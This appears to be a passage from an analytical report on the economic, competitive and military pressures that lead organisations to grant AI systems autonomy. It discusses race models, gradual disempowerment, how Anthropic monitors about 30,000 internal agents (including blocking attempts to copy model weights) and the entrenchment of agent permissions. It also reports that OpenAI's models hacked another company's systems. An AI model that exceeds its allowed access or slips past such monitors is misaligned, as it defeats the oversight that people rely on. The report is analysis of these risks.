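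Drexler calls agents one class of product among others, rather than "a natural or necessary engine of progress". He argues that a general-purpose agent offers no compelling value over a collection of services that can do the same jobs. He thinks human oversight need not slow AI research, because people can guide and monitor the work from outside its central loop. He also thinks competition gives organisations little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI.

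This is a good reply to the idea that valuable AI must have open-ended goals, but a weaker one to the idea that people will stop approving what AI does. Translation is one of Drexler's examples of a service, and hardly anyone approves a translation sentence by sentence. A company could also connect a hundred bounded services so that the whole chain acts without human approval.

On strategic decisions, the speed formula supports his view up to a point. Suppose choosing a project's goals takes a thousandth of the project's original time. If machines do the rest of the work fifty times faster, letting them choose the goals too raises output by only about 5%, which hardly justifies losing control of the goals. If the machines become a thousand times faster, letting them choose doubles output.

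Services may also be easy to turn into agents, which Drexler lists among the risks of his own proposal. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues more broadly that anyone who could build an aligned general system could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent. Keeping AI as a set of services therefore depends on people's choices as well as on what is technically possible.

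### What an economy of agents might be worth

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) tries to estimate the difference. He compares a "Tool World", where AI only makes people more productive, with an "Agent World", where AI systems can replace workers and researchers and copy themselves.

Both worlds start with the same economy in 2025. In Tool World, only people supply the labour that produces goods, so population growth limits it. In Agent World, total labour is the number of human workers plus the number of AI agents multiplied by each agent's productivity, which ranges from one to ten times a person's. The number of agents grows as society buys more computing hardware. Because many of these quantities are guesses, Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values.

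Agent World's economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's, and was about three and a half times as large by 2045. A few extreme runs account for much of this difference. The median gap was 2.6 points a year, which over twenty years compounds to an economy roughly two-thirds larger. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

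The result follows largely from the assumptions, as Sytsma acknowledges. By definition, Tool World depends on a slowly growing human population and Agent World doesn't. He also assumes that agents are perfect substitutes for workers, that the transition causes no disruption, and that safety and alignment are solved. In terms of the break-even calculation, he finds that autonomy is worthwhile after setting the expected loss from errors to zero.

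The two worlds also differ in capability, since only the agents can do a whole job alone. The 3.8 points are therefore closer to the value of a new supply of workers than to the value of removing human review from a given system. Still, they suggest how much a government might think it was giving up by keeping AI as a tool. Sytsma also estimates that safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP would justify that choice, depending on how much one dislikes risk. He calls this threshold relatively modest, given that the danger of choosing agents could include human extinction.

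### Long tasks and the cost of failure

An agent that works alone may also fail, and someone has to pay for the failed attempts. On long tasks this can cost more than a person would have charged.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. If an agent with that success rate has the same chance of failing in each hour of work, it succeeds a quarter of the time on ten-hour tasks and one time in 256 on forty-hour tasks. Suppose computing costs $20 per hour of human-equivalent work, checking each finished attempt costs $100, and a person charges $150 an hour. The agent then needs two attempts on average to complete a five-hour job, which costs $400, against $750 for the person. A forty-hour job takes an average of 256 attempts and costs about $230,000, against $6,000 for the person.

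These prices are invented, and the assumption of constant risk may be too pessimistic. If an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early hours, the forty-hour job might take about 20 attempts and cost around $18,000, which is still three times the person's price. If the risk is constant, cheaper computing wouldn't make the agent competitive, because the checks alone would cost $25,600.

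Researchers disagree about whether the real costs of AI agents are rising. Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, argues that there is moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is growing exponentially, so their ability to do longer tasks may partly reflect heavier spending. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found instead that the cost of AI relative to human labour, measured at the task length where each model succeeds half the time, had not risen across successive frontier models. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months.

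That is fairly strong evidence that progress doesn't depend on ever higher spending, but a particular agent still faces the problem when it takes on a task well beyond its range. The evidence also concerns a 50% success rate. Under the constant-risk assumption, the agent that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes.

Owners can reduce the cost of failure by checking the work partway through. If someone checks the forty-hour job every five hours and the agent redoes only the five-hour stretch that failed, the cost changes as follows.

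| Task length at which the agent succeeds half the time | Check only at the end | Check every five hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | about $230,000 | $3,200 |
| 40 hours | $1,800 | about $1,750 |
| 80 hours | about $1,270 | about $1,670 |

Regular checks turn a prohibitively expensive job for the weakest agent into one that costs about half as much as hiring a person. They make almost no difference for the middle agent and waste about $400 for the strongest. A cost-conscious owner would therefore let the strongest agent work alone for a full week, provided that a failed attempt wastes only time and money. If the agent could also corrupt the customer database, the owner would have to add that loss to the cost of every period without checks.

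## How does competition push organisations to grant autonomy?

A company can give an AI system more autonomy than its managers think wise because they expect a rival to do the same. The break-even calculation applies to an owner who doesn't have to consider rivals. When a company does have a rival, keeping human review can also lose it customers. The pressure to grant autonomy is even stronger between armies.

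### Two firms and one choice

Suppose the payments company and its only rival must each decide whether a person has to approve an agent's changes to its apps. While both keep this review, each earns $10 million a year. A firm that drops it releases new features sooner and takes $4 million of business from a rival that still reviews. But errors that reviewers would have caught cost the firm $3 million a year more than it saves on their wages.

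| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps review | $10m each | company $6m, rival $11m |
| Company drops review | company $11m, rival $6m | $7m each |

Each company earns $1 million more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it, and each earns $7 million instead of the $10 million it would have earned if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has misjudged the risk, and either would have kept review if it had no competitor.

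A better model can create the dilemma. If errors cost $5 million, a firm would keep review even if its rival had dropped it, because it would lose $4 million of business but avoid $5 million of losses. An upgrade that cuts the cost of errors to $3 million would lead both firms to drop review, although a monopolist would keep it until the cost had fallen to zero. Competition therefore leads firms to loosen oversight earlier, while the system still makes mistakes that they would rather pay to catch.

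In the table, the firms choose only once. Firms that compete for years can watch each other, and each can keep review as long as the others do. This is easier with two firms than with twenty, and it only works if each firm can tell whether the others' reviewers actually read what they are given to review.

### What pushes the other way

Liability, insurance, reputation and demand for reliability all change the numbers in the table. If customers could sue for $2 million of losses that they now absorb, errors would cost the firm $5 million and both firms would keep review. An insurer that charged $2 million more to cover unreviewed systems would have the same effect, even before the first accident. Some customers may also prefer the firm that reviews. If enough do, dropping review wins only $2 million of business, less than the $3 million that errors cost.

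Reputation is probably weaker, since customers have to notice a failure and trace it to the missing reviewer.

All of these work better against frequent small errors than against rare huge ones. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster costs society an average of $5 million a year. But a firm worth $50 million can lose only $50 million, so its owners face an average loss of only $50,000 a year. They will therefore drop review for a modest gain.

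Rivals can also try to agree on restraint, and Anthropic seems to have reasoned along these lines in 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models, dropped an earlier pledge to pause unilaterally. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Both actions are consistent with a firm that prefers joint restraint but won't hold back alone, though also with one that simply found its pledge inconvenient. And a pledge about development bears only indirectly on how much autonomy anyone grants the finished model.

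### More rivals, and rivals who know more

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster to a team.

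When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, skimping on safety does. The model assumes that the teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, that level is µ/(*en*) for *n* teams, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and so run a 60% risk of disaster. The other formulas in the paper give these risks for the same values:

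| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals raise the risk in the first row because a team's recklessness causes harm only if that team wins. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so the expected harm from skimping on safety falls, while the benefit of getting ahead stays the same.

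When all the teams know each other's capability, the risk of disaster rises because the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If it took any more care, the second team would find it worthwhile to take a bigger risk than the leader and overtake it. The leader's safety level therefore equals its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

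Neither result holds in every case. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Full knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skimping on safety strongly affects who wins. With two teams, and µ and enmity both at 0.2, it lowers the risk from 89% to 67%. General ignorance is never the worse option in the model, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can undermine the trust that an agreement needs.

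Dropping human review is one way to cut back on safety, so the model applies to autonomy, but only loosely. The race in the model happens once, and the winner takes everything. A payments company that falls a month behind can catch up, so it has much less reason to risk dropping review.

### Displacement

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how competition could increase AI autonomy even if no manager ever changed their mind, whereas the payoff table requires a manager to decide to loosen the controls. The paper expects companies that keep strict human oversight to suffer a serious disadvantage against those that hand substantial control to AI, possibly until they cannot compete at all. Companies that hand over control would then take their place. This process doesn't require any AI to seek power or capabilities to jump.

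How fast competition spreads autonomy depends on how much of an advantage autonomy gives. Suppose firms that let AI act alone start with a tenth of a market and grow by 20% a year, while firms that keep people involved grow by 10%. The first group would need about 25 years to reach half the market. If it grew by 50% a year instead, it would need about seven. Autonomy could spread much faster through imitation, since a worried board can copy a competitor's policy in an afternoon.

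Kulveit and colleagues add three pressures to this one. Firms can copy an AI for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings payroll taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI. And once people expect a job to be automated, they stop training for it, which makes the automation harder to undo. This matters particularly for human review, because a company that wants its reviewers back may find that nobody has learned the job.

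The larger worry is what happens when economies and governments no longer need people. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so businesses have to please both. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might stay rich but lose their say over where the economy goes. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to meet basic needs.

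Dan Hendrycks makes a similar argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), but he applies selection to the AI systems themselves. Systems vary, developers copy some more than others, and the traits that get a system copied spread. He expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends only on which organisations grow, rather than on what AI systems will be like, so it better explains why autonomy would rise even if the systems were perfectly obedient.

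### Does displacement need too much to go right?

Competition pushes organisations to grant autonomy only if removing people is still an advantage after counting the mistakes. If one in eight firms that let AI act alone collapses each year and the rest grow by 20%, the group as a whole grows by only 5%. Competition can therefore favour firms that keep human review, provided they grow faster than that.

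Failures weed out reckless firms only if they come soon enough. At a 2% yearly risk of collapse, the reckless group still grows by nearly 18% a year, and four-fifths of its members survive a decade. Many cautious firms could be gone before the failures became obvious. This argument holds for rare disasters, which people worry about most, but it doesn't show that granting autonomy gives firms an advantage in the first place. In the McKinsey survey, large companies were scaling their use of agents while smaller firms' use stayed flat, which isn't what one would expect if hesitant firms were already failing.

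Another assumption is that nobody changes the rules for everyone at once. A firm that keeps review isn't at a competitive disadvantage if the law makes all its rivals keep it too. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies that profit from replacing people will use their money to influence the state and public opinion. That is plausible, but companies also lobbied against seat belt requirements and lost. The answer is stronger when governments are competing too, because a country that restrains its own industry may fear falling behind another.

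Owners may lose control even if their AI systems obey them, which answers a third objection, that owners could stay in charge by telling their systems to keep them there. The owner of the payments company wants both to keep control and to stay in business, and an obedient system can't deliver both if competition makes them incompatible. The central problem seems to be that aligning each system with its owner doesn't remove a conflict between owners. The payoff table shows that such a conflict can arise without any AI.

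Finally, Kulveit and colleagues assume that economies and states serve people fairly well today, though not completely or in every instance. If this assumption is too optimistic, people have less to lose, but they would also be in a weaker position to resist.

### Speed in war

A missile that flies a kilometre per second and first shows up on radar 20 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. If a sailor needs 15 seconds to read the screen and decide, five remain for the shot. Against a missile twice as fast, the sailor never gets to decide. Navies have therefore long fitted ships with guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can pick out and fire at incoming missiles automatically. (Time pressure doesn't settle the matter alone, since nuclear powers keep people in the decision to launch.)

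Jamming is a second reason, because a drone that needs its operator's approval is useless once the enemy cuts the radio link. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone deployed in February 2025 that works without a radio link and can reportedly choose and attack its own targets.

American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Between these two are weapons that act alone while an operator watches and can step in.

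The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level that fits every case. The directive also doesn't cover cyber weapons. So a commander could loosen control a good deal without anyone changing the rule.

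Even so, militaries have held back from using their weapons' full autonomy. Anduril's Altius drone can find and track targets and run a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. Israel's Harpy could detect and destroy radars on its own from the early 1990s, yet Just Security finds no report that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon hasn't directly denied doing so. These thirty years of restraint suggest that militaries can resist competitive pressure, but they may also reflect technical limits, since these weapons could misread their surroundings or be hacked.

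That restraint came under pressure in 2026. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders in a January memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This policy is close to the race model's equilibrium. The memo also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that slows AI down and isn't written into law, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In June a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

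KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that gives some idea of how guidelines fare in such a climate. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. But the principles were never binding, some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample.

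Some recent measures preserve human oversight despite the pressure for speed. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon believes "speed wins", but its rules that took effect in September require a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software, where a hidden bug could do serious harm, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports.

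### When one supplier refuses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a supplier that tried to keep a limit on autonomy while its rivals didn't. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background, which is largely undisputed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

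In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake might do. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the concerns understandable and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept.

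Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred it from defence work.

The courts have split over whether this was legal. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, applying a different law, upheld the exclusion from defence contracts by two votes to one. The majority found that the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department has since stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to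 rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

This looks a lot like displacement. A supplier insisted on a limit, the customer pointed to other suppliers that didn't, and the supplier lost the work. The department could carry on without Claude, which also shows how little one refusal can achieve when substitutes are available.

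But market competition explains only part of the case. If the department had simply bought from someone else, as the California court said it was free to do, Anthropic would have lost a contract worth up to $200 million. The government went much further and tried to stop every defence contractor from dealing with the company. The case also doesn't show that any AI system gained autonomy. The department wanted the authority to decide for itself, and Directive 3000.09 still applied to whatever it decided.

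The damage to Anthropic also fits poorly with the strongest form of the displacement argument, which holds that those who resist eventually disappear. The company says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. But on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by listing on the stock market, more than any company had raised that way before, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors still backed it after it lost one very large customer, perhaps because most of its other customers weren't asking for autonomous weapons.

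## Why do AI laboratories let models do AI research?

The company that builds a new model is often the first to give it wide autonomy. Its staff can use the model before any customer does, a practice researchers call internal deployment. They also have plenty of work that suits an agent, and each gain in that work helps them build the next model.

### Why developers go first

Suppose a researcher wants to speed up the code that trains a small test model. An agent can try fifty changes overnight and measure whether each one makes training faster. A bad change wastes perhaps $40 of computing. If a researcher's check costs $10 and catches half of the bad changes, checking saves money only when more than 10/(0.5 × 40), or 50%, of the changes are bad. A laboratory that cares only about cost should therefore let the agent run unchecked even if two in five of its changes fail. Review would still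 be well worth its cost if the same agent could ruin a $50 million training run.

Laboratories have good reason to delegate code and small experiments early. Models have also become much better at this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark.

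These errors are cheap only if they stay inside the laboratory, and an owner who prices a failed experiment at $40 could badly underestimate the cost of one that doesn't. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training this summer after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Skilled researchers are also scarce and expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and that staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year. The total supply of chips grew slightly faster, about 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory's own supply grows as fast, it has more computing power per researcher each year, and agents can help to use it.

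Competition is another reason laboratories let models do research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies have a strong incentive to take people out of the loop because whoever automates research first could gain a decisive advantage. Automation can make research cheaper, as it does refunds at a payments company, but it may also get a laboratory its next model sooner.

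Laboratories also give a safety reason. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated researcher could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July, and about 12% of the part used for research done by AI. Anthropic's agents seem to use a larger share of their computing power for safety than the company does overall, but most of it still goes to other work.

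### The research feedback loop

A better model speeds up research, the research produces a better model, and researchers then delegate more to the new model. "Recursive self-improvement" usually refers to some version of this loop, often to the extreme case where a model builds its successor without human involvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask the more precise question of when progress would keep accelerating even if a laboratory stopped adding staff and chips.

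Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given capability. Past discoveries affect how fast researchers make new ones, usually by using up the easy ideas. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which help find further improvements. Each of these effects has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

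a + b × c > 1,

where *a* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of discovery, *b* is the effect of model capability on that rate, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on capability.

For example, if *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the sum is 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms then speeds up discovery by only 0.6%, so the percentage growth rate falls over time unless the company adds people or chips. If agents became useful enough to raise *b* to 1.8, the sum would be 1.1 and growth would speed up.

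Automated AI research can stall at steps that still depend on people. If agents can run experiments but can't tell which ones are worth running, their work has to wait for people who can. At Anthropic, Claude writes so much code that human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That gives the company a reason to let models review code too.

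Computing power can be the constraint instead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If an experiment occupies the chips for a week, removing an hour of human approval saves well under 1% of the time. A shortage of chips therefore gives laboratories less reason to remove people, at least from decisions about large experiments.

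AI may also improve only some parts of the process, and by Amdahl's law the other parts then limit the overall gain. Some parts are close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. A shortage of good training data could have the same effect.

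*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds delay as a factor. If an improvement takes six months to produce a better research tool, the loop can repeat only twice a year, however large each gain is. Some of the gain may also be lost before it reaches the tool, and further improvements may become harder to find as models advance.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, an AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, while an AI at AL4 "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level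 prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where a system would have to act alone to find a problem, work out a solution, test it and deploy it.

The monthly figures from March to August were 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%, according to Globaia, a website that charts data on AI. Most of the rise came between April and May and between June and July. New models could explain those jumps, but so could noise in the ratings or a change in how teams worked. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, but in mid-November Globaia's chart still ended in August.

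According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

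When Globaia had its model rate the model's own work, the ratings agreed fairly well with those of staff, though this practice invites suspicion. Globaia reports that the model's ratings matched a staff member's exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time.

Being within one level is less reassuring when the headline figure of 26% depends on the line between AL3 and AL4. Roughly 65% of the work was at AL3, so if the judge wrongly rated a tenth of it AL4, the headline figure would rise by six or seven percentage points. That error couldn't produce most of the rise since February unless the judge had also started rating similar work higher over time.

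The index describes how people actually divide the work, so it is better evidence about autonomy than most benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about power, because a person still approves the result at AL4 and the count gives no special weight to the most important decisions. Epoch AI rated 62 research tasks across leading laboratories and judged that AI already leads in writing code, reviewing it and launching training runs. It put choosing what to work on, allocating computing power and deciding what to release at level 1, where AI helps people think but people make the decisions.

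### Supervising 30,000 agents

In August, agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform made more than a billion decisions, with about 30,000 agents working at any one time. If a person spent ten seconds on each decision, the company would need about 17,000 full-time reviewers, and it uses automated monitors instead.

One monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, to stop fast, irreversible harm, such as an agent copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In August it blocked more than 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. Staff review each blocked action within a week.

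A second monitor checks the transcripts afterwards for signs of slower-developing problems, such as misalignment. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Further automated checks rank these, and people read about 50 a week, which is between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts.

That is still supervision, and it may catch more than tired reviewers would. But most actions now take effect without a person approving them first. For single actions, these agents are mostly at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, even where someone approves the finished task.

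The low block rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt harmful actions or that the monitor misses most of them. To show which is true, Anthropic would need to plant harmful actions among the agents' own actions and publish how many the monitor caught. The same test on the second monitor would show whether 50 human reviews a week are enough.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

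By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

Running time doesn't measure output, since an agent that spends a day on a dead end is still counted as working a full day. OpenAI's success rates are more informative. They generally rose between January and July on tasks of various lengths, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition of the intern, which includes human direction, but the intern is still some way from a system that a laboratory could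 leave alone for days. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that the company's staff also came to intervene less often but didn't stop altogether.

Researchers mostly use the agents for coding, technical help and monitoring training runs. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few people came.

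### Can agents do the research itself?

The best outside test suggests that people still make those decisions themselves partly because agents make them badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers, having spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' results.

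The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, most collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas resembled the human authors' first ideas, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When the AI reviewers they consulted found serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

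Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Developers have since released stronger models. More importantly, a laboratory doesn't need its agents to write publishable papers. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving a measurable score. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents could greatly speed up the loop without the judgment they lacked here.

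The division of labour fits the claim that autonomy rises with capability. Laboratories delegate engineering, which agents do well, and keep the choice of research questions, which agents do poorly. The evidence would be stronger if agents became good at choosing questions and laboratories then let them do so. Laboratories might not, because people may want to keep making those decisions even if agents would make them better.

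### Is AI research getting faster?

Surveys are a poor guide to how much AI tools help. In one by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI tools had tripled their speed but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR suspects that even those figures may be too high. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. In the same review, METR argued that research could accelerate substantially well before AI automated all of it.

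Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after spending time inside the company. According to Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

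Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. Including other companies' models in the earlier trend reduces the speed-up to 1.4 times, which would be more accurate if Anthropic was only catching up with its competitors in 2025. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

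A doubled pace does not necessarily contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who think the loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration. They estimate that each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. The 9% figure is a rough calculation from engineers' reports of their own productivity, and there is ample evidence that the figure has been rising.

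The two findings are compatible because progress can be much faster than it would be without AI and still slow down once the company stops adding people and chips. At 9%, the loop has about three-fifths of the strength it needs to sustain itself. A gain from extra staff then leads to a further gain roughly three-fifths as large, and so on, for a total of about two and a half times the first gain. Above the threshold, each further gain would be larger than the one before.

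METR cannot yet tell whether the speed-up is a one-off jump or an accelerating feedback loop. It attributes the speed-up mainly to AI that assists researchers, and says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. If so, a laboratory could keep people in charge of those parts today and lose little speed. If agents learned to do that work well, keeping people in charge would slow the laboratory more, because people would then be the slowest step.

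## What changes when other systems depend on an AI?

Once other software and people's jobs rely on an AI system, the permissions it already has become hard to withdraw, though this dependence doesn't grant it new ones. As a result, its autonomy mostly rises, when it might otherwise have risen and fallen with its owner's confidence.

### How dependence builds up

Suppose the payments company handles 2,000 refund requests a day with 20 clerks. It starts by giving an agent read access, and the agent summarises each request for the clerk who decides on it. If the company switches the agent off, the clerks read the requests themselves and work a little more slowly.

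After a few good months, the company gives the agent write access and the credentials (logins and keys) it needs to act on accounts. The agent now issues the refunds. The clerks have moved to other work but still know the job, so they could take over refunds again within days.

Other teams then connect the accounting software and the customer app to the agent. Both programs send it requests and wait up to two seconds for a decision. Nobody has extended the agent's authority, but if a manager now wants a person to approve each refund, the approval will take about a minute, and the requests will have timed out by then. The company would have to rewrite both programs before it could bring back human review.

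Finally, the company closes the refund desk and keeps two clerks, who handle disputes and may also get out of practice. If each clerk can approve 400 refunds a day, the two can approve 800, and another 1,200 pile up daily. Switching the agent off altogether would stop refunds.

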